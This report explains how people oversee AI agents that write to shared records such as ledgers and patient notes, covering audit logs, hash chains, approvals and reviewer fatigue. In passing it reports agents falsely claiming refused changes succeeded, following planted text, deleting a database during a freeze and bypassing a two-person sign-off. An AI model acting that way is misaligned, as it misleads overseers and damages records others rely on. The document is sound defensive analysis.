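# Human oversight of AI agents that maintain shared records

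## What it means for an AI agent to keep a shared record

Human oversight of AI agents that maintain shared records means finding out what an agent has changed in a record, noticing when a change is wrong, and correcting it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools. It runs programs, calls online services and, increasingly, changes stored data. A shared record is a ledger, database, file or wiki that several people or programs read and rely on. A write is any action that adds, changes or deletes an entry in the record. An overseer is a person who is responsible for checking an agent's writes and can stop or correct them.

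Researchers define "agent" differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools for taking actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goal, which includes many chatbots that only talk. For a shared record, the agent's tools matter most. An agent that can only read a ledger can mislead the person who asked it a question, but one with write access can mislead everyone who opens the ledger afterwards.

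Suppose a small firm has a bookkeeping agent that reads incoming invoices and posts each one to the accounts. It posts a laptop under office supplies, although the firm's rule is to treat laptops as equipment and spread the cost over three years. The books still balance. The firm's accountant oversees the agent and may look at that entry at the end of the month, at the end of the year, or never.

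Suppose an AI support agent at an online shop changes a customer's delivery address after a chat. The warehouse, the billing department and the next support worker all read the new address. For the team leader who oversees the agent, its report that it made the change is weak evidence. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a test of 19 models on business systems such as the help-desk program Zendesk, reports 290 rule-breaking runs in which the model made a false claim, most often that a refused change had gone through. The failures were visible only in the trace, the step-by-step log of what the agent's tools did.

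The third case is a tool that listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the patient's file. The draft enters the file only after the doctor reads and signs it, so the doctor is the overseer. If the draft has 50 milligrams where the doctor said 5, and the doctor signs it, the nurse, the pharmacist and the next hospital will all read 50 milligrams as the doctor's own statement.

### How widely agents write to business records

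Public data measure AI agents' writes to shared records only indirectly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. Few of those tools touch business records. Software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads of servers (the packages that hold the tools), while business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 5%. But the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads count installations, often by developers trying something out, and the data exclude companies' private tools. The figures are therefore better evidence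 that such writes are increasing than of how common they are.

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about a million tool calls sampled from actual use. Nearly half were for software engineering, while finance, sales and customer service each accounted for a few percent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements by looking at each call separately, and the sample covered only one provider's traffic. The low share of irreversible calls is also less reassuring for records, because someone has to notice an error before it can be reversed. An accountant can correct a laptop purchase posted to the wrong account in a minute, but the error can remain for years if nobody notices it.

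The US Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. These figures cover AI of every kind, so presumably considerably fewer firms have agents that write to their records.

### Why a shared record differs from a private answer

A wrong answer in a chat reaches one person, who can doubt it and ignore it. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a tax example to show how the risk grows when an agent can change records. An agent that reads financial statements to estimate last quarter's revenue leaves the books unchanged. If it also reconciles the statements and files the return, each step changes an accounting record or submits a binding document, and a mistake can lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. The researchers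 add that because such agents change the records a company relies on to operate, failures can spread before anyone detects them.

Errors in a shared record spread partly because people act on entries without waiting for a check. If an address is wrong, a parcel can be sent to it the same afternoon. Many of the readers are also programs, which do not question what they read. Ang and colleagues describe a single request to a web service that triggers business logic, starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. An overseer who sees one write in such a case may be seeing only the first of five actions.

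Later entries also build on earlier ones. When the next laptop arrives, the bookkeeping agent looks up how the firm booked the last one and does the same, so a mistake in one entry is repeated in the next. Agents can also be misled by text that someone has deliberately planted in a record. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* placed misleading text in messages, ticket comments and documents, where many people can write, and every model tested followed at least one piece of it.

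A shared record can also leave it unclear who wrote an entry. The patient's note carries the doctor's name even if the doctor chose none of the words. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure and found 224 in which people could not tell where information came from or whether a human had checked it. In most of these, a chatbot had invented a source, and the counts reflect what reached the press, not how often things go wrong. But one case closely resembles a shared record. Amazon created shop listings for independent retailers by copying from their websites without their knowledge, and some listings showed prices and stock that did not match the retailer's own. To shoppers, these looked like ordinary merchants' listings. If readers trust an entry because of its supposed author, they have no reason to check it, and anyone who does doubt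 it may not know whom to ask.

### Four kinds of damage

Deletion is the plainest way an agent can damage a shared record. Wang and colleagues recount several cases. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a business's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. In another case, an agent erased the database of the company PocketOS along with its backups. People quickly notice the loss of a whole database, but they may miss the loss of one row, such as an invoice, because it leaves no odd-looking line behind.

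A wrong entry that looks right is harder to find. The laptop under office supplies is a silent error, meaning it triggers no failure message and passes the automatic checks. There is some evidence that errors of this kind make up a larger share of the damage done by better models. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for edits in reversible pairs. In one pair, the model split a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A perfect editor would return the original, so any difference is damage. Weaker models did most of their damage by dropping content, while the strongest models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. A reviewer who counts the lines before and after will catch a dropped line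 but miss a changed amount.

Small errors can also accumulate. An agent that charges 40 cents too little sales tax on each invoice will not alarm anyone, but after 20,000 invoices the firm owes 8,000 dollars. AccountingBench tests for such errors by having models close a company's books month after month. Laban and colleagues ran their edits in long chains. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had damaged about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged 50%. Short trials predicted this damage poorly. Two models that scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

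About 80% of the loss came from a few bad rounds, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points. The rounds between them were nearly perfect, but nobody repaired the large mistakes made in the bad ones. The 25% figure does not carry over to bookkeeping in general, because the test favoured tasks that rework a whole document, which the researchers found much harder for models than local changes. An agent that posts single lines through accounting software has less opportunity to garble the rest of the ledger. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores by a further 6 points on average. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and scores within OpenAI's GPT family had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 over 16 months of releases, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

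The last kind of damage is a write that the agent had no authority to make, even though the entry may be accurate. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking service. It could not restore the place, and the person who lost it had never dealt with the agent. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an engineer's inherited access rights, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The software allowed both actions, but nobody entitled to approve them had done so. An overseer who checks only whether entries are true will miss that the agent lacked this approval.

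### From a wrong entry to its correction

A wrong entry is corrected only if four steps succeed. First, the system has to log the write in an audit trail that records who made it, when, on whose authority, and what the entry said before. Second, something such as an automatic alert, a random sample or a customer's complaint has to bring the entry to a person's attention. Third, that person has to recognise that the entry is wrong. Fourth, someone has to undo it.

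As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong entries. The system logs 95% of them adequately, some check selects 60% of those, reviewers recognise 50% of the selected entries as wrong, and staff undo 80% of the ones reviewers recognise.

| Step | Invented rate | Wrong entries still on course for correction | Corrected in the end if this rate rises by 5 points | Corrected in the end if this step never fails |
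|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 95% | 950 | 240 | 240 |
| Selected | 60% | 570 | 247 | 380 |
| Recognised | 50% | 285 | 251 | 456 |
| Undone | 80% | 228 | 242 | 285 |

The product is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 228. No single step does worse than a coin toss, and 772 of the 1,000 errors survive. (The model is a little strict, since now and then someone repairs an entry that the system never logged properly.)

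In this example, improving recognition would add the most corrections. An extra percentage point at any step adds the current total divided by that step's rate, so a point adds the most at the step with the lowest rate. An extra point of recognition adds 228 ÷ 50, or about 4.6 corrections, while an extra point of logging adds 228 ÷ 95, or 2.4. Perfect recognition would add 228 corrections, and perfect logging would add 12. However, some steps are harder to improve than others. A firm might raise selection by five points in an afternoon with a new alert rule, but need a year of training to raise recognition by the same amount.

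In real organisations the steps are not independent. Multiplying the rates works as long as each rate describes the entries that survived the previous step. It fails when someone measures the rates separately, on different sets of errors, or changes one rate and assumes the others will stay the same. For example, if the firm sends every logged entry to its reviewers, selection rises from 60% to 100%, and the total in the table rises to 380 corrections. But the reviewers now have far more to read, most of it correct. If their recognition rate drops from 50% to 30%, the total is 950 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 228, the same as before the change.

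The steps are also linked because a wrong entry that an alert rule misses will often look ordinary to a person. If a better rule flags another 95 wrong entries, but these are so plausible that reviewers recognise only 20% of them as wrong, the gain is about 15 corrections, not the 38 expected from the average rate.

The table understates the value of logging, because recognizing and undoing errors both depend on it. If a log omits the earlier value, a reviewer cannot see what changed, and anyone restoring the entry has to guess what to put back. If complete logs also raised recognition to 60% and undoing to 90%, the firm would correct 324 of the 1,000 errors instead of 240.

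## Audit trails: recording who changed what, and proving the log is intact

When the firm's accountant finds the laptop recorded under office supplies, the accountant needs to know whether the agent put it there, who gave the agent the job, and which account the invoice was in before. The accountant can learn this from the audit trail only if it contains those details and nobody has altered it since.

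### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the clerk had posted the laptop invoice correctly, under equipment, and the agent moved it to office supplies a week later. A complete log entry for that change might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Log entry number | 3 |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Agent | bookkeeping-agent-02, version 3.1 |
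| Acting for | R. Haas, accounts clerk, through the month-end agent |
| Authority | May edit supplier invoices under 2,000 dollars until 18:00 that day |
| Tool call | Update invoice 2086, field "account" |
| Value before | Equipment |
| Value after | Office supplies |
| Rule check | Passed, rulebook version 12 |
| Approval | Not required below 2,000 dollars |
| Result | Accounting software confirmed the change |
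| Document read | Supplier's invoice (PDF) |
| Stated reason | "Supplier lists the item as office goods" |
| Hash of log entry 2 | 7c1e…90ab |

The last row holds a short code computed from the previous log entry, which makes later tampering visible.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logger that stores most of these details for every action an agent takes. It logs the model's proposal, the command that ran, and the resulting change separately, because the three can differ. For example, if the accounting software rejects an agent's request to move an invoice, an overseer who sees only the request will think the invoice moved.

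The approval row needs an entry even when no approval was required, because a blank could also mean that the agent skipped a required approval. When a person approves an action, the prototype records who approved it, when, and what they saw on the screen. The researchers recommend adding a digital signature tied to that one action. Without it, any program that can write to the log could record a false approval.

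Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, omit items on this list. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires twelve fields, but none identifies the person who gave the instruction. To protect privacy, it also bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, so an accountant who had only the log could not read either account name. The firm would have to keep those values in a separate store, linked by entry number. The sample entry in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) names the person and everyone in between, but it omits the values before and after the change, which a firm would have to add itself.

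### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to accounting software is to give it the clerk's login. The log then records the agent's actions under the clerk's name, so nobody can tell later which of them made a given change. The agent also gets all the clerk's permissions, just as Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights. The firm cannot revoke the agent's access without also locking out the clerk.

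The log should also name the person on whose behalf the agent made the change. Suppose a sales trainee who may not edit invoices asks the bookkeeping agent to raise one. The agent has permission, so the software accepts the change, and a log that names only the agent shows a permitted action. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the system should check authority at each tool call, including whose authority the agent is using and for what task. The paper traces authority through the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and the tools. After reviewing 89 sources, it concludes that few documented systems can reliably trace an action to a person,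 keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. This is a judgement from the literature, and nobody has measured how many systems fall short.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends giving each agent a unique identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. This is harder for agents than for staff because a main agent may create a helper for one task and delete it a minute later. The helper needs a temporary credential, and the log must be kept after the helper is gone. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each agent that signs log entries to use its own key, never a long-lived shared one. They also forbid agents to remove or reorder earlier names in the chain of delegation, since the month-end agent could otherwise drop the clerk's name when it hands the job on.

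Each log entry should record the agent's version number along with its identity. If the agent starts recording laptops as office supplies on the day of a software update, the update is a likely cause, and the accountant can use the version number to find other entries to check.

### The agent's stated reason is a claim

In the example, the agent's stated reason for moving the invoice is that the supplier lists the item as office goods. The model generated this reason, which may have little to do with how it chose the account. The reason may also be false. In the Era by Eon benchmark, models reported successful changes after the software had refused them. Even if the supplier does list the item as office goods, that doesn't justify the entry, because the firm's rule depends on what the item is. The accountant can still use the reason as a lead and check the supplier's invoice.

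Designers disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging it, including the plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because reasoning traces vary between models and versions, raise privacy problems, and may be covered by the model maker's ban on customers storing them. For a shared record, I expect leaving it out would lose little if the log has the source document and the values before and after each change, since these reveal the mistake. Reasoning is more useful for finding out why an agent keeps making the same mistake.

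The same doubt applies to the rest of the log if the agent writes it. Sharif permits this in the simplest set-ups but notes that such an agent could omit or alter entries about itself. A better arrangement is to send every request from the agent through a gateway, a separate program that writes the log. In another draft on the IETF's site, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform signs each log entry with a key that the agent does not hold, so the agent cannot forge entries. Both arrangements protect the log from the agent, but not from a firm that runs the gateway and wants to hide a mistake.

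A log entry made only after a change cannot show that anyone checked the agent's authority beforehand. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif therefore requires the gateway to log each write twice, once before it with the decision to allow it and once after it with the result. If the program crashes between the two entries, the second will be missing, and an overseer will know to check whether the invoice changed.

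### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The basic protection for a log is to make it append-only, so programs can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Access permissions or write-once storage can enforce this. But an administrator may be able to get round the permissions and alter the log. Hashes let an outside auditor check for such changes rather than rely only on the firm's word that nobody made any.

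A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Even writing an amount as 1240.0 instead of 1240 changes the hash, so both Sharif and Bindschaedler's team prescribe one fixed way of writing out an entry before hashing it.

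In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry. Suppose someone at the firm edits log entry 3 to hide that the agent moved the laptop. The hash of log entry 3 changes and no longer matches the copy in log entry 4. The forger can update that copy, but this changes the hash of log entry 4, so log entry 5 must be updated too, and so on to the end of the log. A computer can do this quickly, and the new chain will be consistent. The forgery can be detected only if someone kept a hash from before the edit where the forger could not change it. For example, the firm could email the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening.

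Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described secure audit logs of this kind in 1999. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt their technique, along with the limit they identified. The technique protects entries written before an intruder takes over the machine, but the intruder can write anything in later entries.

A chain is also slow to check. To confirm one log entry, an auditor must recompute every hash from that entry to the last trusted one, which could mean a million entries. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how a log built as a Merkle tree, a branching structure of hashes, allows much shorter proofs.

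On a day with eight log entries, the firm hashes each one, giving H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and so on up to H78. It combines those four hashes the same way to get H1234 and H5678, then hashes that pair to get a single hash, the root. The accountant receives the root that evening and keeps it.

Months later, the accountant wants proof that the log entry about the laptop was number 3 that day. The firm gives the accountant entry 3 and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678.

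| Step | Hash supplied by the firm | What the accountant computes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | H3, from the log entry itself |
| 1 | H4 | H34, from H3 and H4 |
| 2 | H12 | H1234, from H12 and H34 |
| 3 | H5678 | The root, from H1234 and H5678 |

If the result equals the stored root, log entry 3 was in the tree and nobody has changed it. The accountant doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may concern other people's salaries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so 16 entries need 4 hashes and 1,048,576 entries need 20, which take up 640 bytes.

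A dishonest firm could still keep two versions of its log and send one root to its accountant and another to the tax office. Each version would pass every check on its own. To rule this out, the two recipients would have to compare roots, or the firm would have to publish one root where everybody can see it.

### Agent Flight Recorder: cost and detection

The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines these methods. It writes each tool call into a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 log entries. It then hashes the root of each tree together with the result for the previous batch, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes only the combined hash on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. The firm keeps the contents of the log and can encrypt each entry under a separate key, which lets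 it give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten positions and counted how often the check noticed.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a log entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a log entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two log entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
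| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% figure means the chain caught changes at nine positions out of ten. It missed changes to the last log entry because no later entry held its hash. But the first three rows describe an intruder who alters the log without recomputing the hashes that follow. An intruder who recomputes them produces a second, consistent version of the log, and only the published roots exposed that. The perfect scores follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the researchers built the prototype correctly.

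Logging an action took a median of 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for a plain log. Closing a batch took about 30 thousandths of a second. A person wouldn't notice either delay. Each log entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272, and 204 of the extra 240 bytes came from the richer fields rather than the tamper evidence. The researchers timed this mostly on artificial workloads, and a check on 38 real actions by a coding agent showed the same pattern.

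At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 log entries would cost 2.30 dollars on a secondary network or 6,885 dollars directly on the Ethereum blockchain. Until a batch closes, an intruder can alter its entries without being detected. A batch of 100 closes in under two minutes at one log entry per second, but a bookkeeping agent that makes 200 writes a day would take half a day to fill one. A small firm would therefore do better to publish at fixed time intervals.

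Most firms probably do not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest a timestamping service or an agreed public log when two parties already trust the same third party. A blockchain makes sense when the parties have not agreed on a third party, for example when two companies dispute whose agent caused a loss. The researchers did not test these alternatives against their own system.

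The researchers' search results may matter more to an overseer day to day. A text search for automatic rule checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the structured field returned just that one. When they asked whether another agent had delegated a harmful action, the text search returned 13 matches and the structured search again returned the right one. The comparison favors the prototype, because the researchers wrote the questions and planted the failures, and a commercial audit product would do better than a plain text file. Still, a reviewer who has to read 79 log entries to find one will probably miss it some of the time.

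### What an intact log cannot show

The proof for log entry 3 shows that the agent moved the laptop to the office supplies account, but not whether that was the right account.

Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for the web, has the same limit. When a browser opens a bank's site, it checks a digital certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. Someone who obtains a fraudulent certificate can impersonate the bank. Certificate authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. *Exploring the Security of Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2020) explains that the logs do not check whether the site's owner authorised a certificate. A fraudulent certificate can therefore remain undetected in an intact log until someone who knows it was not authorised sees it.

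An intact log can also be incomplete. If an agent reaches the database without going through the gateway, the gateway logs nothing and every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their prototype does not guarantee completeness. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, but they have not built this.

A firm can reduce the problem by allowing changes through only one route. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design for medical billing in which agents cannot change the shared data themselves. They send proposals to a central component, and only that component can make changes. It writes exactly one log entry for each decision, including the reason for any refusal. Sterling proves mathematically that the design has these properties, but notes that real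 software has bugs and recommends a second layer of monitoring. The proof also assumes that people have written the rules correctly.

Another check is to compare the agent's log with the accounting software's log. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each service records requests as they arrive, whatever the agent reports. If the software shows nine changes on a given day and the agent's log shows eight, one change bypassed the agent's log. The check fails if the service doesn't keep a log or if everyone involved colludes.

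Tamper evidence is useful only if someone examines the log, and research on Certificate Transparency shows that this checking can be unreliable. Website owners could read the public logs themselves, but the logs grow by about 15 million entries a day, so most owners rely on monitors, services that search the logs and list every certificate issued for a site. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) examined how reliable these monitors were, and its extended 2021 version reported that they "frequently fail to return a complete set" of a site's certificates. An owner could therefore receive a partial list and conclude that nothing was wrong.

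In *Reliability of Monitors*, an online discussion, Ayer (2023) objected that the researchers had misused Cert Spotter, the monitor he wrote, which may weaken their result for that service. But *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), by several of the same researchers, reports more problems with monitors. For 52 days they compared six monitors' answers about roughly 6,000 sites and 8.26 million certificates. Disagreements between the monitors led them to 14 potential faults in how the services were designed or built. They also point out that nothing in the system ensures that a monitor works correctly.

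These studies measured incomplete searches, not how often a firm opens its agents' logs. Still, the monitors exist only to search logs, and outsiders can test them. An accountant who searches an agent's log for every changed invoice probably uses a tool that has been tested less thoroughly and gives no warning when it misses some. Running the same search with a second tool, as the researchers did, is an easy precaution.

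### What standards bodies ask for

No finished standard yet covers the logs of AI agents. The two IETF proposals are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed. Sharif's second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF lists the first version as an individual submission with no assigned route to publication. Kühlewind and Birkholz, also submitting as individuals, updated their draft on 7 September 2026 and left the exact log formats to future work. A firm that adopts either proposal now may have to change its log format later.

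The Singapore Consensus is non-binding guidance with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to log inputs, tool calls and outputs, and to let users inspect what an agent did for them. They ask organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs from tampering and to set up alerts on them. They also cite Google's warning that logs contain sensitive data and become a target for attackers.

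They also say that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates EU law, because the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but no cryptographic protection, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. According to Bengio and colleagues, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence argues that organisations cannot benefit from agents without working out how identification, authentication and authorization apply to them. Neither the initiative nor the center's argument specifies which fields a firm should log.

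### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws can set different periods. Six months is short for financial accounts, since an annual audit may reveal an error made eleven months earlier. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, partly for this reason.

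These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and the evaluation of employees. Bookkeeping is not listed, so the duties usually won't apply to an agent that only posts invoices, though they may well apply to one that edits staff evaluations. AI built into certain regulated products, including some medical devices, also counts as high-risk, so whether the tool that drafts patient notes is high-risk depends on whether it qualifies as one of those devices.

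The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. This date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three logging articles and the rules on human overseers. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies. The legislators explain in the regulation's recitals that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Sharif's draft of 19 August still gives the old date.

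## Approvals and alerts: choosing which changes a person looks at

A bookkeeping agent that makes 200 writes a day adds more than 4,000 entries to its log in a working month, and the firm's accountant will read very few of them. Software therefore has to help choose which changes the accountant looks at. It can block certain writes, hold others until a person approves them, and let the rest through with an alert for any that look wrong.

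### Checks that need no person

The simplest control is to withhold a permission. An agent whose login lets it add invoices but not delete them cannot delete one by mistake or because someone planted an instruction in a document. If permissions match what the user has delegated, they also stop writes that the agent has no authority to make. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze that was evidently only an instruction, since the agent still had the access it needed. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud division, recommends enforcing such limits at the gateway, before the agent can act, instead of relying on a document that describes them.

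Users tend to widen an agent's permissions as they use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets it run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice.

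A database constraint is a rule that the database enforces on every write. For example, a constraint can require each invoice to name an existing supplier, or prevent two invoices from one supplier from sharing a number. It can also block changes to a month that the firm has closed, or prevent the deletion of a customer who still has unpaid invoices. If the database recomputes the sales tax and rejects any invoice that differs, an agent that charges 40 cents too little fails on the first invoice instead of repeating the error 20,000 times. But constraints only catch errors that someone has written a rule for, and few firms will have a rule that can identify an invoice as being for a laptop.

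Accounting software that uses double-entry bookkeeping also checks the agent's entries. Each transaction appears as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two totals must match. If the agent enters 1,200 dollars on one side and 1,020 on the other, the software rejects the entry. If the agent debits 1,200 dollars for the laptop to the wrong account, office supplies, and credits 1,200 to the supplier, the software accepts the entry because the totals match.

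| Kind of damage | Narrow permissions | Database constraints | Debits equal credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Stop it if the agent has no right to delete | Stop it where other entries depend on the missing one | Catches the loss of one side of an entry, but not of both |
| Wrong entry that looks right | Little help where the agent may write | Stop impossible values only | Catches unequal amounts only |
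| Small errors that add up | Little help | Stop those the database can recompute | Misses them if both sides have the same error |
| Write without authority | Stop it if permissions match the authority | Stop a few, such as changes to a closed month | No help |

What gets past all three is mostly the silent error, which only someone who knows what the entry should have been can catch.

### Approval before a write

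Banks and accounting departments have long applied the maker-checker rule, under which whoever proposes an entry may not be the one who approves it. A slip then gets through only if two people miss it, and a fraud needs two people to collude. When an agent proposes the entry, a person becomes the checker. (Whether a second agent can do the checking is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

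Who should review a change depends on the risk. If an accounts clerk tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment it prepares, one person has both requested and approved the payment, and the firm loses the protection against fraud that comes from separating those jobs. But the clerk may be the best person available to catch the agent's mistakes, because the clerk knows what the task was. A firm worried about both fraud and mistakes needs the clerk to check small entries and someone else to approve payments.

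A proposed write waits for approval in a holding area outside the record, such as an unsigned draft of a patient's note or a list of pending journal entries. The agent submits the old value and the new one, and readers continue to see the old one. The software makes the change only after the approver accepts it. The approval should cover those exact values, so that the agent cannot alter the proposal afterwards. The software should also check that the old value is still in the record. If a colleague has corrected an invoice in the meantime, the approver agreed to replace a value that is no longer there, and the proposal has to go back.

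Waiting for approval can also cause problems. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system applies a safe default. For a shared record, the default is usually to leave the entry unchanged, but if a customer's new address waits for approval over a weekend, a parcel sent that Saturday will go to the old address.

To keep the queue short, AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead. Medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval first. In the bookkeeping firm, the agent might post a new invoice under 2,000 dollars by itself, notify the operator when it moves an old invoice to another account, and wait for approval before it changes a supplier's bank details. AWS sells tools for building such a system and offers no measurements of how well the sorting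 works.

Size and reversibility can both mislead as criteria for choosing which changes to review. If a person reviews only large changes, the 40-cent tax errors all get through, and a supplier can avoid review by splitting a 6,000-dollar bill into four invoices of 1,500 dollars. A limit on the running total per supplier would catch the split bill but not the tax errors. Reversibility can depend on when the review happens, since a change to a delivery address can be undone only until the parcel has left.

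### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Sending reviewers more entries may not help if they then recognise fewer of the errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that more requests can even make a system less safe, because each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

Turan, an independent researcher, studied a guard, which is a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to a person. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored the rest. The test set was 125 actions by a coding agent, including 54 ambiguous cases and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Turan was the only person who labelled the actions, and marked 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

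The guard did poorly when measured. To let no dangerous action through, it had to send nearly every safe one to the reviewer too. Averaged over all thresholds, about 37% of the actions it let through were dangerous, compared with 66% of the whole set. That is much better than chance but far from good enough to act on. Using Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, lowered the figure only to 35%.

Turan also tried to measure how far reviewers agree on what is risky, using three language models instructed to play different reviewers. Their agreement in labelling the set was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The score partly reflects how differently Turan described the roles, so it is weak evidence of how far three accountants would agree.

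The tiring reviewer exists only in simulation. Turan assumed that the chance *r* of catching a dangerous action depends on the number of reviews so far, *n*, and on a capacity *C*:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there. If the guard sends all 125 actions for review, the catch rate is 20% for the last 60.

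| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard lets a probably safe action skip review, the reviewer reaches every later action in the queue sooner and slightly less tired. Any dangerous action that skips review is certain to go through, but up to a point, the benefit of a less tired reviewer outweighs that risk.

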